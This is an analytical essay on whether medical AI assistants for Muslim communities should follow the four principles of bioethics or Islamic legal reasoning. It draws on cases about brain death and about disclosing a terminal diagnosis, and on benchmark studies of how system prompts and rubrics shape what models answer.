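# Setting the values of medical AI for communities guided by Islamic bioethics

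## The four principles, Islamic legal reasoning and how a medical assistant gets its values

Medical AI assistants use large language models to answer questions about illness and treatment from patients, families and clinicians. Developers and researchers mostly judge their ethics by four principles that two American bioethicists proposed in the 1970s: respect for autonomy, beneficence, non-maleficence and justice. Many Muslims instead reason about medical ethics from Islamic law or ask a religious scholar, and scholars often disagree. Anyone who builds an assistant for these users has to decide whose ethics it should follow.

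Suppose a father in intensive care has had a large bleed in the brain, and his doctors have declared him brain dead, meaning that his brain has permanently stopped working, although a ventilator still fills his lungs and his heart still beats. His daughter asks the hospital's assistant whether the family may let the doctors take him off the machine. An assistant working from the four principles would probably explain that the law in her country counts brain death as death, that the ventilator can no longer help him, and that the family can ask for time to say goodbye. All of that may be true without answering her question. If by "may" she means what God permits, then it is unsettled whether her father has died, because Muslim jurists disagree about whether brain death counts as death. An assistant that presents the legal definition as settling the matter takes a side in that disagreement,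 probably without anyone at the hospital having chosen that side.

### The four principles

Tom Beauchamp and James Childress published the first edition of *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* in 1979 and the eighth in 2019. Bioethicists call their four-principle approach principlism. Each principle covers several duties, which *Empirical investigation of the ethical reasoning of physicians and molecular biologists* lists in a table. Respect for autonomy includes a negative duty not to put controlling constraints on a person's autonomous choices. It also gives clinicians positive duties to disclose information, check that the patient understands it and is choosing freely, and help the patient decide. Beneficence requires clinicians to prevent harm, do good, and weigh an action's likely benefits against its likely harms. Non-maleficence is the duty not to inflict harm. Justice concerns fair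 treatment and the fair distribution of resources.

These duties are prima facie, a term that goes back to the philosopher W. D. Ross. A prima facie duty binds unless a weightier duty conflicts with it in a particular case. None of the four principles ranks above the others in advance, so Beauchamp and Childress use balancing to settle conflicts in particular cases. *Compassionate Principlism* quotes their example of a doctor who has promised to take her son to the library when a patient turns out to need her late at work. She considers how urgent the library trip is, whether they could go another time, and whether a colleague could cover for her. If the patient would probably die without her, the patient's need outweighs the promise.

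Beauchamp and Childress use specification to apply principles to kinds of case rather than single cases. Annoni (2025), in *Toward a Global Bioethics*, quotes their definition, "reducing the indeterminacy of abstract norms", which means spelling out when, how, by whom and to whom a norm applies. "Do no harm" on its own gives a ventilator team almost no guidance. One hospital might specify it as a rule to stop ventilation once two doctors have confirmed brain death, after giving the family a day to gather. Another might count it as a harm to withdraw support from a patient whose religious authority regards him as still alive. Annoni points out that, for Beauchamp and Childress, two conflicting specifications can both be legitimate as long as neither contradicts the "common morality", the universal norms that in their view all morally committed people share. They place shari'ah-based principles,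 along with Talmudic law and professional codes, among the "particular moralities" that fill in the details of those norms.

Some critics deny that any common morality exists. Childress and Beauchamp (2021) reply in *Common Morality Principles in Biomedical Ethics* that these critics have misunderstood the claim. In *Islamic Medical Ethics*, a primer for clinicians, the physician Aasim Padela (2007) writes that secular ethics starts from human nature and social obligation, while Islamic ethics starts from faith in God. On this view, Islamic law has its own foundation, so a Muslim jurist might object that it does not need the four principles.

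Value specification in AI is different from specification in Beauchamp and Childress's sense. It means stating which values a system should act on and how it should settle conflicts between them. Williams, Zannone and Mateen (2026) argue in *Alignment Plausibility*, which is mainly about mental health support, that such a statement gives developers something to train towards, and gives clinicians, regulators and users from other cultures something to object to. But a statement such as "Respect autonomy, avoid harm, be fair" leaves every norm abstract, so it does hardly any specifying in Beauchamp and Childress's sense. Williams and colleagues think current statements are too abstract in this way, because a general commitment to the user's wellbeing does not get a model to hold back reassurance that would feed a patient's avoidance, and models still flatter people despite promises that they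 will not. Even after specifying a norm, which a clinician could then apply directly, a developer still has to get the model to follow it.

### How a jurist reaches a ruling

In *Medicine and Shariah*, Padela (2021) defines Islamic bioethics as the use of the Islamic tradition to address moral questions that arise from biomedicine and health care. He distinguishes it from "Muslim bioethics", the study of what Muslims do when they face such questions. If a survey found that most Muslim families in a city agree to withdraw ventilation after brain death, the finding would be evidence about those families, but a jurist would not treat it as a ruling.

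Shari'ah, literally "the way to the water", is the path of right action that God has determined. Fiqh, literally "understanding", is the law that human scholars have worked out from the revealed sources. The Sunni schools of law, or madhhabs (Hanafi, Maliki, Shafi'i and Hanbali), are traditions of method and rulings named after the jurists who founded them. All four work from the same four sources in the same order.

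A jurist looks first to the Qur'an. By Padela's count in the 2007 primer, it has 6,326 verses, of which about 500 deal explicitly with legal rulings, mostly on worship and religious duties, so no verse directly answers a question about ventilators. The second source is the Sunnah, the sayings, actions and silent approvals of the Prophet. The jurist learns of these through collected reports (hadith) and has to assess their reliability and relevance. The third source is consensus, though the schools differ over whose agreement counts. The Malikis prefer to restrict it to the Prophet's companions and the generation after them, while the Hanafis and Hanbalis set no limit of time or place. The fourth is analogy, which extends a settled ruling to a new case if the reason behind the ruling also holds there. The textbook example extends the ban on wine to other drinks that intoxicate. Individual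 schools add lesser tools, including public interest, local custom, and a departure from strict analogy where it would produce an unfair result. The Ja'fari school, the main Shia one, keeps the Qur'an, the Sunnah and consensus but replaces analogy with human reason.

The jurist finally assigns the act to one of five grades: obligatory, recommended, permitted, discouraged or prohibited. Each carries a consequence in the hereafter as well as a meaning in this life. The grades matter for the daughter's question because "you may stop the ventilator" and "you ought to stop it" are different rulings. An assistant that answers "Islam allows it" tells her less than a jurist would.

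New technologies seldom fall under a settled case, and writers on them lean heavily on legal maxims, short general rules that jurists use across the whole of the law. Chin, Al-Balas and colleagues (2023), in *Islamic Perspectives on Polygenic Testing and Selection of IVF Embryos*, list the five main ones:

- matters are judged by their objectives;
- certainty cannot be overruled by doubt;
- hardship begets facility;
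- harm must be eliminated;
- custom is authoritative.

Necessity (darura) is the rule that serious need can make a normally forbidden thing permissible. Chin and colleagues attach it to the maxim on hardship. A standard medical example is abortion when the pregnancy threatens the mother's life, which the jurist accepts as the lesser harm.

The maxims rest on the aims of the law (maqasid), the goods that Islamic law is held to protect. The usual list is religion, life, intellect, lineage and property, though Padela's primer lists honour and integrity instead of lineage.

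Chin and colleagues apply the maxims to choosing among IVF embryos by genetic scores for intelligence, height or fair skin, and conclude that the practice conflicts with the spirit of the law. In its favour, the technique does not alter the genome and so does not tamper with God's creation. But its purpose is not to cure or prevent disease, and its benefit is uncertain because embryos from the same two parents differ too little for selection to achieve much. Fertile couples might also go through IVF for no medical reason. Jurists rank needs from essentials through complementary needs to embellishments, and the lower the need, the stricter the conditions for permitting something doubtful. Chin and colleagues class this use of embryo selection as an embellishment. They also note that custom almost everywhere expects parents to love their children whatever their gifts.

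The reasoning is orderly, but much of it consists of judgements that the maxims do not dictate. Chin and colleagues allow that the cost would be exorbitant in a farming village and a trivial luxury in a rich oil state, which affects how well it fits the aim of protecting property. They do not offer their analysis as a fatwa, and they end by calling on scholars, doctors and scientists to debate the matter and issue one. The ventilator case also leaves room for judgement. A jurist who finds brain death doubtful can invoke the maxim on certainty and go on treating the father as alive, while a colleague who trusts the neurologists can answer that no doubt remains.

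Scholars also disagree about method. In his 2021 book, Padela describes a proposal by the Muslim thinker Tariq Ramadan to drop the traditional way of producing fiqh and reason instead from the aims of the law, with those aims revised in light of modern science. Padela sees both merit and shortcomings in the proposal. Anyone programming "Islamic reasoning" into an assistant would first have to take a position on this dispute.

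### Who issues fatwas, and what force they have

A fatwa is a qualified scholar's or council's answer to a religious question, and a mufti is a scholar qualified to give one. Islam has no single clergy, and muftis answer questions in mosques, on websites and on call-in programmes. According to Padela's primer, a mufti has to base a fatwa on the sources of the law and fit it to the circumstances behind the question. A fatwa copied from a website was therefore written for somebody else's circumstances. Questioners can in principle compare opinions and follow the one with the stronger argument, but most consult one mufti they trust because of his school, background or learning.

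For medicine, councils have become at least as important as individuals. They include national bodies, such as Malaysia's Department of Islamic Development and the Islamic Fiqh Academy of India, and international academies under the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation (an association of Muslim-majority states) and the Muslim World League (a Saudi-backed organisation). From the 1980s the international academies took on more bioethical questions and brought in physicians to help. Jurists and physicians reason together and publish joint decisions, a procedure known as collective ijtihad (the effort of deriving a ruling). Padela reports that Mohammed Ghaly, who studied the academies' proceedings, found that the physicians' role went so far beyond expert testimony that they could be called "co-muftis". Muslim doctors also have religious authority at the bedside, since jurists often let them decide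 when an illness is serious enough to excuse a patient from the Ramadan fast.

A mufti's fatwa or an academy's decision is not binding in the way a judge's ruling is, unless a state chooses to enforce it. But Moosapour, Mashayekhi and colleagues (2018), in *General approaches to ethical reasoning in Islamic biomedical ethics discourse*, observe that a fatwa defines a religious duty for the believer who follows it, and that doctors and patients act on fatwas where national law is silent. Legislation sometimes follows. In 1999 Ayatollah Khamenei, then Iran's supreme leader, issued a fatwa permitting infertile couples to use donated embryos, eggs and sperm. Clinics acted on it, and the Iranian parliament later passed an act on embryo donation.

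Khamenei's fatwa also illustrates how Shia authority differs from Sunni authority. A Sunni Muslim may ask any qualified mufti, while a Shia Muslim ordinarily chooses one marja', a senior jurist whose rulings lay followers adopt, and stays with him. If the family in the intensive care unit is Shia, they probably need to know what their marja' has ruled, and a survey of the Sunni schools will be of little help.

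### The physician's conduct

Much Muslim writing on medical ethics is not law. Adab, a literature on good conduct and the formation of character, produced manuals for judges, students and physicians. The most celebrated medical manual is *Adab al-Tabib* ("Practical Ethics of the Physician") by Ishaq ibn Ali al-Ruhawi, who practised in the ninth century in Ruha, a city of the caliphate. Its twenty chapters cover the physician's faith, his care of his own body, the behaviour of patients' visitors, drugs that pharmacists have spoiled, and how to tell a quack from a doctor. Al-Ruhawi, who was born a Christian, quotes Aristotle, Galen and Hippocrates in support of religious belief. Al-Razi, chief physician of hospitals in Baghdad and Rayy, wrote a book on mastering the passions as a companion to one of his medical textbooks, and drew more on Plato than on Islamic theology.

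The genre continues in the Islamic Code of Medical Ethics, which a conference in Kuwait produced in 1981. Its eleven parts cover subjects from professional secrecy to the doctor's role in war, and many Muslim medical schools have adopted its oath. A secular colleague could accept much of the code. Moosapour and colleagues found that Islamic writers mostly use the same language as everyone else when they discuss honesty with patients, research on human subjects or the allocation of scarce resources, but turn to fatwas for matters such as abortion and transplantation.

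Padela argues in the 2021 book that a purely legal vision is too narrow for Islamic bioethics, and the ventilator case supports his view. A ruling on withdrawal would settle whether the doctors may stop, but not how to speak to a frightened daughter, which is the kind of question al-Ruhawi wrote about. Adab assumes a physician with a soul to improve. That is a poor description of a language model, but a developer can still aim for patience, candour and discretion in its answers.

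### Where an assistant's values come from

Training is the deepest layer of a medical assistant's values. Williams and colleagues hold that every AI system has values, whether or not anyone has written them down, because training reinforces some answers and discourages others. In pre-training, a model learns from enormous collections of text and picks up the assumptions in them, including what Williams and colleagues call culturally narrow ideas of distress and recovery. In post-training, developers turn the raw model into an assistant with examples of good answers and with judgements, by people or other models, about which of two answers is better.

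A written statement of values can steer that second stage. In constitutional AI, a model uses a written list of values, the constitution, to compare candidate answers. A "reward model" is trained to imitate its choices, and the assistant is then trained to score well with the reward model. Because each step only approximates the one before, even a well-written clause about religious rulings could lose much of its content before it reaches the assistant.

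The large developers publish such statements. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) states that it plays a crucial role in training Anthropic's model Claude and directly shapes Claude's behaviour. According to Anthropic's announcement, *Claude new constitution*, the instructions that count come from Anthropic, the operators who build products on the model, and the end users. OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that every policy and instruction has an authority level. A fairly small set of hard rules applies to everyone, while developers and users can override a larger set of defaults. OpenAI keeps revising the text, most recently on August 18, 2026 according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026), so the defaults may change after a hospital has built a product on OpenAI's models.

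The hospital itself can steer the model through the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured its effect in *MedConstBench*. They gave ten open-weight models 400 clinical dilemmas and 400 questions from an existing medical-ethics test, each time under one of four conditions: no ethical instructions, the American Medical Association's principles, World Health Organization guidance on AI for health, or a short "first, do no harm" prompt. The other nine models scored each answer from 0 to 2 on twelve criteria, three for each of the four principles. The models' scores had a correlation of 0.76 with human raters' scores, close to the 0.79 between the raters themselves.

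On the dilemmas, beneficence scores initially averaged 1.89 and barely changed under any prompt. Autonomy and justice scores started lower and changed most. Eight of the ten models scored best overall with the WHO text. It raised MiMo-7B's score from 1.52 to 1.71 but lowered Llama-3-8B's from 1.57 to 1.25, with losses on all four principles.

These are small models by the standards of late 2026, and the collapse of one of them may be weak evidence about the strongest systems. But the same ethical text can have opposite effects on different models, so a hospital has to test its wording on the model it uses. None of the prompts was religious, and the scoring does not measure fidelity to Islamic law. One criterion penalizes answers that default to professionals or institutions deciding for the patient. An answer that sent the daughter to her mufti might lose marks under that criterion, though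 it could regain them under another that rewards respect for individual preferences and values.

Values can also enter through retrieved documents. Many assistants search a chosen collection before they answer and add the passages they find to the prompt. A hospital could load an academy's decisions or the published rulings of several muftis, and the model could then quote an actual ruling where it might otherwise have produced one from memory. Whoever picks the collection has a good deal of power, since a ruling that is not in it will seldom reach the family. The model's training and the hospital's instructions still govern how it uses the passages.

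The user comes last, and can tell the assistant in a saved setting or in the conversation that she follows the Hanafi school or a particular marja'. Under a scheme like OpenAI's, this can override a default. OpenAI's example is a user who asks the model to insult him for fun, a request that should generally override the low-level policy against abuse. A user's stated preference cannot override a hard rule, and a contrary instruction from the hospital will usually override it.

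A developer or hospital could fill these places in four main ways. The assistant can keep the four principles as its ethics and treat the family's religion as part of what respect for the patient requires. It can reason to an answer from the sources, maxims and aims of Islamic law. It can present the rulings of qualified jurists and follow the one from the patient's own school or scholar. Or it can explain the medicine and refer the religious question to a human scholar.

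## The case for keeping the four principles

Many Muslim writers on medical ethics find all four principles in the Qur'an and the sayings of the Prophet, so they see no need to choose between the principles and Islam. Aksoy and Elmali (2002), in *The Core Concepts of the 'Four Principles' of Bioethics as Found in Islamic Tradition*, call the four principles one of the latest formulations of "age-old common sense principles". If that is right, an assistant that respects patients' choices, benefits patients, avoids harming them and treats them fairly already behaves much as a Muslim patient would want, and a developer would gain little by replacing the four principles with a religious code.

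There are also practical reasons to keep the four principles, since a hospital treats people of several faiths and of none. Chamsi-Pasha and Albar (2013), two physicians in Jeddah, write in *Western and Islamic bioethics* that a Muslim doctor should act in the best interest of any patient, Muslim or not, without imposing his own religious views. An assistant built on the four principles can follow the same rule. A Muslim patient's faith then shapes her care through her own choices, and the assistant does not have to decide which school of Islamic law is right.

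The four principles might also fill a gap in Islamic writing on the end of life, which still lacks a general normative theory, according to *Normative account of Islamic bioethics in end-of-life care*. Writers deduce answers from classic paradigm cases, which leaves them little flexibility as medicine changes. Some religious scholars have also endorsed secular principles directly. *Review of national research ethics regulations and guidelines in Middle Eastern Arab countries* reports that the Islamic Organization of Medical Sciences had Muslim scholars examine a set of international guidelines on research ethics. The scholars judged the guidelines' ethical principles fully compatible with Islamic law.

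### The principles in Islamic sources

Autonomy is the hardest of the four principles to match with Islamic teaching. Chamsi-Pasha and Albar cite the verse "there is no compulsion in religion" and others that leave each person free to believe or disbelieve. Those verses are about faith, so deriving a patient's right to refuse dialysis from them takes a further argument. Chamsi-Pasha and Albar want clinicians to explain the options and leave the decision to the competent adult. But they also hold that God entrusts people with their bodies, so that nobody may mutilate himself, take drugs or end his own life, and they write that "personal choices are only accepted if they are the 'right' ones". The right they attribute to Beauchamp and Childress is much broader, letting patients choose whatever they find appropriate. They add that relatives often share in the decision, and they expect Western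 attitudes to spread among the educated young.

In *The 'four principles of bioethics' as found in 13th century Muslim scholar Mawlana's teachings*, Aksoy and Tenik (2002) search for each principle in the major works of Rumi, the Sufi poet and theologian known as Mawlana. They find autonomy in his insistence that people really choose and must answer for their choices. In one of his stories, a thief caught in a garden protests that God's servant is only eating God's fruit. The owner ties him to a tree and beats him, saying that God's servant is hitting another of God's servants with God's stick.

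Aksoy and Tenik read Rumi as holding that others should respect a decision a person makes freely and with *'ilm*, or knowledge. This resembles informed consent, but they suggest that knowledge outranks individual autonomy, and they say that scripture and the Prophet's example limit what anyone may choose. A well-informed patient who chooses a prohibited treatment may therefore not meet their conditions for autonomy, despite meeting a bioethicist's conditions.

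Aksoy and Tenik have much less trouble with beneficence. The Qur'an promises that whoever does an atom's weight of good will see it. When a scorpion stung one of the Prophet's companions, another asked whether he might recite a healing prayer over him, and the Prophet replied that anyone able to benefit his brother should do so. Rumi compares a sick person's heart to a house full of smoke, and kindness to opening a window. The Islamic principle differs in motive, since doing good is an act of worship that God rewards. Aksoy and Tenik admit that this can look like self-interest, but answer that reward is not the main motive. The difference probably wouldn't change an assistant's answers.

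In support of non-maleficence, Chamsi-Pasha and Albar cite the Prophet's command that there be "neither harming nor reciprocating harm". They also cite a maxim that avoiding harm takes precedence over bringing good, although a much greater benefit can justify some harm. The maxim ranks non-maleficence above beneficence by default, whereas Beauchamp and Childress rank no principle in advance.

In a sharper departure on the same pages, Chamsi-Pasha and Albar use Aksoy and Elmali's example of a starving man with nothing to eat but pork. He is religiously obliged to eat enough of it to stay alive. Chamsi-Pasha and Albar add that his autonomous decision is irrelevant, because eating is itself a treatment in such a case and refusing would harm his health and life. Most bioethicists who work from the four principles would let a competent adult refuse.

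Islamic texts offer plenty of support for justice. The Qur'an describes God's messengers as bringing a balance so that people may uphold justice, and forbids believers to let hatred of others lead them into injustice. Chamsi-Pasha and Albar retell a story in which the caliph Umar judged between a Muslim and a Jew and found for the Jew. They also quote a verse in which God commands justice and the doing of good and forbids evil, and beside its phrases they write the names of all the four principles except autonomy. Aksoy and Tenik note that cultures share the concept of justice but hold very different conceptions of it. They consider Rumi's conception closer to a communitarian one, which defends each individual's rights by protecting the good of the community.

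Both papers therefore conclude that the four principles are rooted in Islamic teaching "with different emphasis". These conclusions are not independent, because Chamsi-Pasha and Albar's concluding sentence repeats Aksoy and Tenik's almost word for word, and Aksoy also co-wrote the paper with Elmali. Ellam and Kheratkar (2026) still hold this position, presenting the four principles as framed within a religious perspective that adds moral and spiritual responsibilities to medical duty.

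### The four principles in AI research

AI researchers have also turned to the four principles. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) notes that current frontier models invoke them too, and *Six Interventions for the Responsible and Ethical Implementation of Medical AI Agents* (2026) proposes evaluating clinical agents by whether they can uphold the principles. Developers need some way to tell whether a change has improved a model, so an ethical framework that researchers can score is attractive to them.

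Hong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *PrinciplismQA*, built a test of 3,648 questions on the four principles, which they call "the gold standard framework in international medical ethics". They drew 2,182 multiple-choice questions from 350 medical-ethics textbooks and 1,466 open-ended ones from case commentaries in the *AMA Journal of Ethics*. Twelve medical experts, four practising physicians and eight postgraduates, checked the material. In one sample case, doctors could defensibly either discharge or restrain a patient. A good answer has to recognise that autonomy conflicts with beneficence and non-maleficence, and compare the two options openly.

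Language models extracted the key points from the published expert commentary on each open-ended case, and the medical experts then reviewed them. Each case has three to eight points. A model earns a full mark for a point it makes, half a mark for one it partly makes and nothing for one it misses, and its score is the share of available marks it earns. Another language model marks the answers. On a sample of 480 answers, its agreement with the average of three clinicians' marks was 0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement. The clinicians' agreement with one another was 0.67.

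OpenAI's o3 scored highest of the 2025 models that Hong and colleagues tested, with 77.5 out of 100. GPT-4.1 scored 72.7, and the best specialised medical model, HuatuoGPT-o1-72B, scored 65.9. Most models did better on the multiple-choice questions than on the cases, which Hong and colleagues interpret as a sign that the models know ethics but can't apply it. But o3 scored 74.4 on the multiple-choice questions and 80.7 on the cases, so the gap may already have closed for the much stronger models of late 2026.

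In Hong and colleagues' results, the weakness on beneficence seems to lie mostly in the multiple-choice textbook questions. GPT-4.1 scored 0.51 on beneficence in those questions but 0.72 in the open-ended cases, about level with its scores there for autonomy and non-maleficence. These scores don't fit the paper's conclusion that models struggle most with beneficence, especially in the open-ended cases.

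Hong and colleagues did not train a model on these rubrics, but they suggest that a larger version of the dataset could support such training. A model rewarded on the rubrics would presumably learn to name the principles in conflict, compare the options, and cover as many as possible of the points that commentators in an American journal tend to make. Much of that would serve Muslim patients well, since patients of any religion need to hear the alternatives when deciding about chemotherapy, for example.

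The results would be more mixed for the daughter who asks whether her family may let the doctors stop her father's ventilator. The model would probably learn to explain the legal definition of death, acknowledge her grief and ask about the family's values. It would earn a mark for explaining that Muslim jurists disagree about brain death only if the commentary on a similar case had raised the point. Since the marking scheme has no deductions, inventing a fatwa would not lower the model's score.

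One beneficence criterion in the rubric that Yang and colleagues used in MedConstBench rewards actively promoting people's welfare "rather than empty evasion or fence-sitting". An answer that fairly described two schools' rulings and endorsed neither could lose marks, depending on the judge. Another criterion is that advice be grounded in "guidelines, principles, or evidence", and the judging model has to determine whether a fatwa counts.

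Yang and colleagues also show how scores help a developer choose a system prompt. They propose discarding any prompt that lowers a model's score on any principle by more than 0.1, then picking the remaining prompt that scores best on the principle the hospital cares about most. When they chose by overall score instead, testing on 30 dilemmas led to the same choice as testing on all 400 in 89% of cases. A test of 30 dilemmas is small enough for a hospital to repeat each time its supplier updates the model.

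*Ethics of AI in healthcare* (Gorelik, Li and colleagues, 2025) makes the broadest claim for the framework. Gorelik and colleagues screened 10,107 articles published up to February 2024, kept the 227 that dealt substantively with the ethics of health AI for patients, and found that every issue in them fitted under the four principles. Each principle came up in a similar number of articles, from 130 for autonomy to 148 for non-maleficence. They conclude that the principles are "comprehensively and internationally applicable" and that regulators should build on them instead of starting afresh.

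The result is weaker than it sounds because the reviewers began with the four principles as their codes. They added 29 narrower codes as they read, but always as subdivisions of the original four, so a fifth principle had little chance to emerge. Some of the classification looks arbitrary. The reviewers put accuracy of care under beneficence but worries about accuracy and reliability under non-maleficence, and they put liability for an AI's mistakes under justice. About 40% of the articles had first authors based in the United States, and only 13 of the 227 touched on cultural diversity or sensitivity.

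Gorelik and colleagues compared their themes with the usual lists of "responsible AI" principles, such as transparency, privacy and accountability. Those lists left out the relationship between clinician and patient, as well as empathy and dignity in care, all of which beneficence covered. A developer choosing between the four principles and a generic AI code therefore has some reason to prefer the four principles.

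### Objections, and the reply from local specification

Finding a principle in a tradition does not show that the tradition gives it the same weight. In Chamsi-Pasha and Albar's paper, for example, a starving man's own choice does not count because of the harm to his life. The justification for a principle can also differ. In his primer, Padela writes that many Muslims, asked where their ethical code comes from, would point to fiqh and shari'ah. Balancing duties may give the same answers as deriving a ruling from the sources for years, then give a different answer about a new technology.

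A scheme that everything maps onto may also give little guidance. The principles work well for classifying dilemmas, even religious conflicts. *Mapping potential cultural and religious tensions in end-of-life care for Muslim patients* first collected the dilemmas that studies described and only then sorted them under the four principles, a more careful order than Gorelik and colleagues followed. But classifying a dilemma does not resolve it. One relative can defend keeping the father on the ventilator as beneficence, because it preserves life, while another can defend stopping as non-maleficence, because it spares his body pointless treatment.

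Gorelik and colleagues answer that the framework was only a starting point, and that it comes with established ways of settling conflicts. Their example is the rule of double effect, which can justify an act with a good and a bad effect if the act is permissible in itself, the person intends only the good effect, the bad effect is not the means to the good one, and the good is proportionate to the bad. Catholic theologians developed this rule. A defender of the four principles who uses it is therefore relying on a religious tradition to decide the case, and a Muslim might reasonably ask why it should be the Catholic one.

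*The "Bio" in Biomedicine* makes a wider complaint about how Muslims have responded to principlism. Some attack it as a neo-imperialist attempt to universalise something local, and others show that Islam codified the same principles long ago. In both kinds of response "bioethics is reduced to principlism", although principlism is one theory among several, including feminist, narrative and religious ones. *Deliberations within the Islamic tradition on principle-based bioethics* (2018) makes a related distinction between "instrumentalist" studies, which show that Western principles are compatible with Islam, and "indigenous" ones, which derive principles from the Islamic tradition itself. Aksoy and his co-authors are in the instrumentalist group, and because they start from the four principles, their search will not identify a fifth.

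The complaint applies more strongly to AI tests than to journal articles, because a reader can disagree with Aksoy, but a model trained to score well on a test is trained to give the answers that test counts as correct. Hong and colleagues leave cross-cultural variation in ethical norms to future work, yet they use the phrase "gold standard" throughout.

The best reply is that Beauchamp and Childress meant communities to specify the principles, not to settle cases with the principles alone. *What is it to practise good medical ethics?* (2015), which offers a Muslim's perspective, accepts that a society's religious background inevitably influences how people perceive and apply the principles. A hospital in Kuala Lumpur could specify "harm" using Malaysian fatwas and still share a vocabulary with a hospital in Boston.

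Evidence from China suggests that people do specify the principles locally, though not always on terms that Beauchamp and Childress would choose. Zhao, Birchley and Huxtable (2025), in *Translation of bioethics across cultural borders*, interviewed 35 palliative-care workers at nine sites in eastern China, where the four principles appear to be the only ethical framework these workers learn in training. The workers called respect for autonomy a golden rule, but all of them tended to put the family's decision first, even against the patient's wishes. Some had settled on honouring the patient's choice once the family had approved it. Zhao and colleagues call this an incomplete translation of the framework, not a failed one. Some workers only partly understood the framework, but the interviews suggest that people can learn and endorse the principles while still deciding by another ethic.

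If Islamic law specifies what counts as a harm, a benefit and a valid choice, then Islamic law determines the answers and the principles only organise them. The principles still have some force, because Beauchamp and Childress give each patient a "fundamental ethical and legal right to know and decide" and would presumably reject a specification that let doctors feed a competent adult against his will. But rejecting it would exclude a position that some Muslim scholars hold, so the framework would no longer be neutral between the traditions. Where the framework excludes no positions, it doesn't help the assistant choose among them.

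Telling a developer to "keep the four principles" is therefore not enough. This hardly matters in much of ordinary care, because Muslim and secular writers want the same things from a doctor who is explaining side effects or protecting a patient's records. It matters in the ventilator case, where the assistant can promise to respect whatever the daughter concludes about her father, but this doesn't help her reach a conclusion, which is why she asked.

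## The case for writing Islamic legal reasoning into the assistant

An assistant that reasoned from Islamic law could give the daughter an argument about whether God permits her family to let the doctors stop the ventilator, which the four principles can't provide. Her question comes from within a tradition that has its own ways of answering it. Telling her that the choice is hers would not answer it, just as it would not answer someone who asks a tax adviser whether an expense is deductible.

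The tradition also has a way of dealing with machines that its texts never mention. Alfahmi (2022) explains in *Justification for requiring disclosure of diagnoses and prognoses to dying patients* that when a medical question does not appear in the primary sources and no earlier jurist has ruled on it, jurists turn to the aims of the law. A collection of fatwas covers only the questions that people have already put to a mufti, but an assistant that had learned this method could in principle address new ones as well.

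Some Muslim clinicians also worry that, without an Islamic framework, hospitals in Muslim-majority countries may import secular protocols uncritically (Hehsan, 2026, *An Islamic ethical framework for artificial intelligence and sedation in critical care*). Muhsin, Hashi and colleagues (2026), in *Can Global Bioethics Benefit From Islamic Jurisprudential Principles?*, describe Western bioethics as stuck between secular liberals, who stress individual autonomy, and conservative Christians, some of whom oppose abortion even after rape. They argue that fiqh, the aims of the law and the legal maxims could offer a more pragmatic approach that also serves non-Muslims. A developer need not accept that claim to want an assistant to reason Islamically for a patient who asks it to.

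### The method as a procedure

Writers on Islamic bioethics usually describe the parts of the method without fixing an order for all of them. Put together, the articles by Alfahmi and by Chin and colleagues suggest a sequence that a developer could write into a system prompt:

1. State the medical facts and how certain they are.
2. Look for a text in the Qur'an or the Sunnah, or a settled ruling, that covers the case.
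3. If there is none, look for a settled case with the same reason behind it and extend its ruling by analogy.
4. Apply the five legal maxims.
5. Check each option against the aims of the law.
6. Weigh the benefits and harms, and assign the act to one of the five grades.

Chin and colleagues compare the maxims to a tool and the aims to a destination, and say that weighing benefit and harm applies to both.

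The first step requires a diagnosis and a judgement of how certain the medical assessment is. Alfahmi quotes an account of the maxim on certainty that ranks degrees of belief. In this account, certainty is the ideal, but a sound medical judgement needs at least "predominant conjecture", which ranks above mild inclination and doubt. A model that estimates a patient's chance of recovery at 3% would therefore still have to assign that estimate to a rank, and a developer would have to decide where the boundaries between ranks lie.

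In the last step, Alfahmi asks how certain each consequence is and whether it affects the public or only an individual. Religion and life come before wealth, because people can replace wealth. As in the rule of double effect, a good outcome cannot excuse a bad intention or a forbidden means, so a doctor may give narcotics to relieve the pain of terminal cancer but not to hasten death. A model that only added up benefits and harms would not make that distinction.

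### Telling a dying patient the truth

On a night shift in a Saudi hospital, Alfahmi looked after an elderly woman dying of colorectal cancer. Her children had told her she had a treatable colon infection and would be home in a few days, and they had insisted that the staff keep the truth from her. She collapsed from blood loss and died without a chance to settle her affairs or say goodbye. Suppose one of her sons had asked the hospital's assistant whether Islam allowed him to keep hiding her diagnosis from her.

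The medical facts are that she is competent and will die soon, and that no treatment can prevent her death. Alfahmi insists that this prediction be based on valid and accurate assessments before anyone breaks the news.

Several Islamic texts bear on the case, though no verse mentions cancer. Islam forbids lying. A verse prescribes a bequest for anyone who leaves wealth when death approaches. In one report, the Prophet counts dying in debt with nothing left to pay it among the gravest sins, and in another he teaches that God accepts repentance until the soul reaches the throat. A woman who expects to go home on Thursday has no particular reason to make a bequest, settle her debts or repent now.

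The family might answer that they could say nothing instead of lying. Alfahmi's reply, which works like an analogy, is that silence has the same effect on a dying patient as a lie, because either one keeps her from putting her material and spiritual affairs in order.

The maxim on intention favours the children, who mean well, but good intentions don't make the lie permissible. Necessity doesn't justify it either, because Alfahmi limits necessity to saving a life or preventing a disability, and the story about the infection can do neither. Custom supports the family, because Saudi families commonly control what doctors tell a patient, but jurists respect a custom only if it does not violate the law. Alfahmi compares this to a custom of leaving everything to one's sons, which cannot cancel the share that the Qur'an gives to daughters.

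Under the remaining maxim, on harm, the jurist must choose the lesser of two harms, using the aims of the law to compare them. Telling the patient may cause distress and could worsen a heart condition. Hiding the truth endangers her religion, because she may not repent in time, and property, because her creditors may go unpaid. Alfahmi treats the risk to creditors as a matter of public interest. The patient's life cannot be saved either way. Since the distress would be temporary and the other losses permanent, Alfahmi concludes that disclosure is mandatory.

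The duty has limits. If a patient is not close to death and has heart disease or major depression, doctors may delay bad news or break it in stages, though they may never lie. They also should not volunteer a precise date of death. Alfahmi cites the verse that no soul knows in what land it will die, and advises doctors to tell a patient who presses them that any timeframe is only a prediction.

An assistant that followed these steps would refuse to help with the story. It could also give the son reasons he might accept, for instance that his mother may owe someone money or want to ask God's forgiveness. An assistant working from the four principles would probably refuse too, but its main reason would be her autonomy, which the family has already decided to override.

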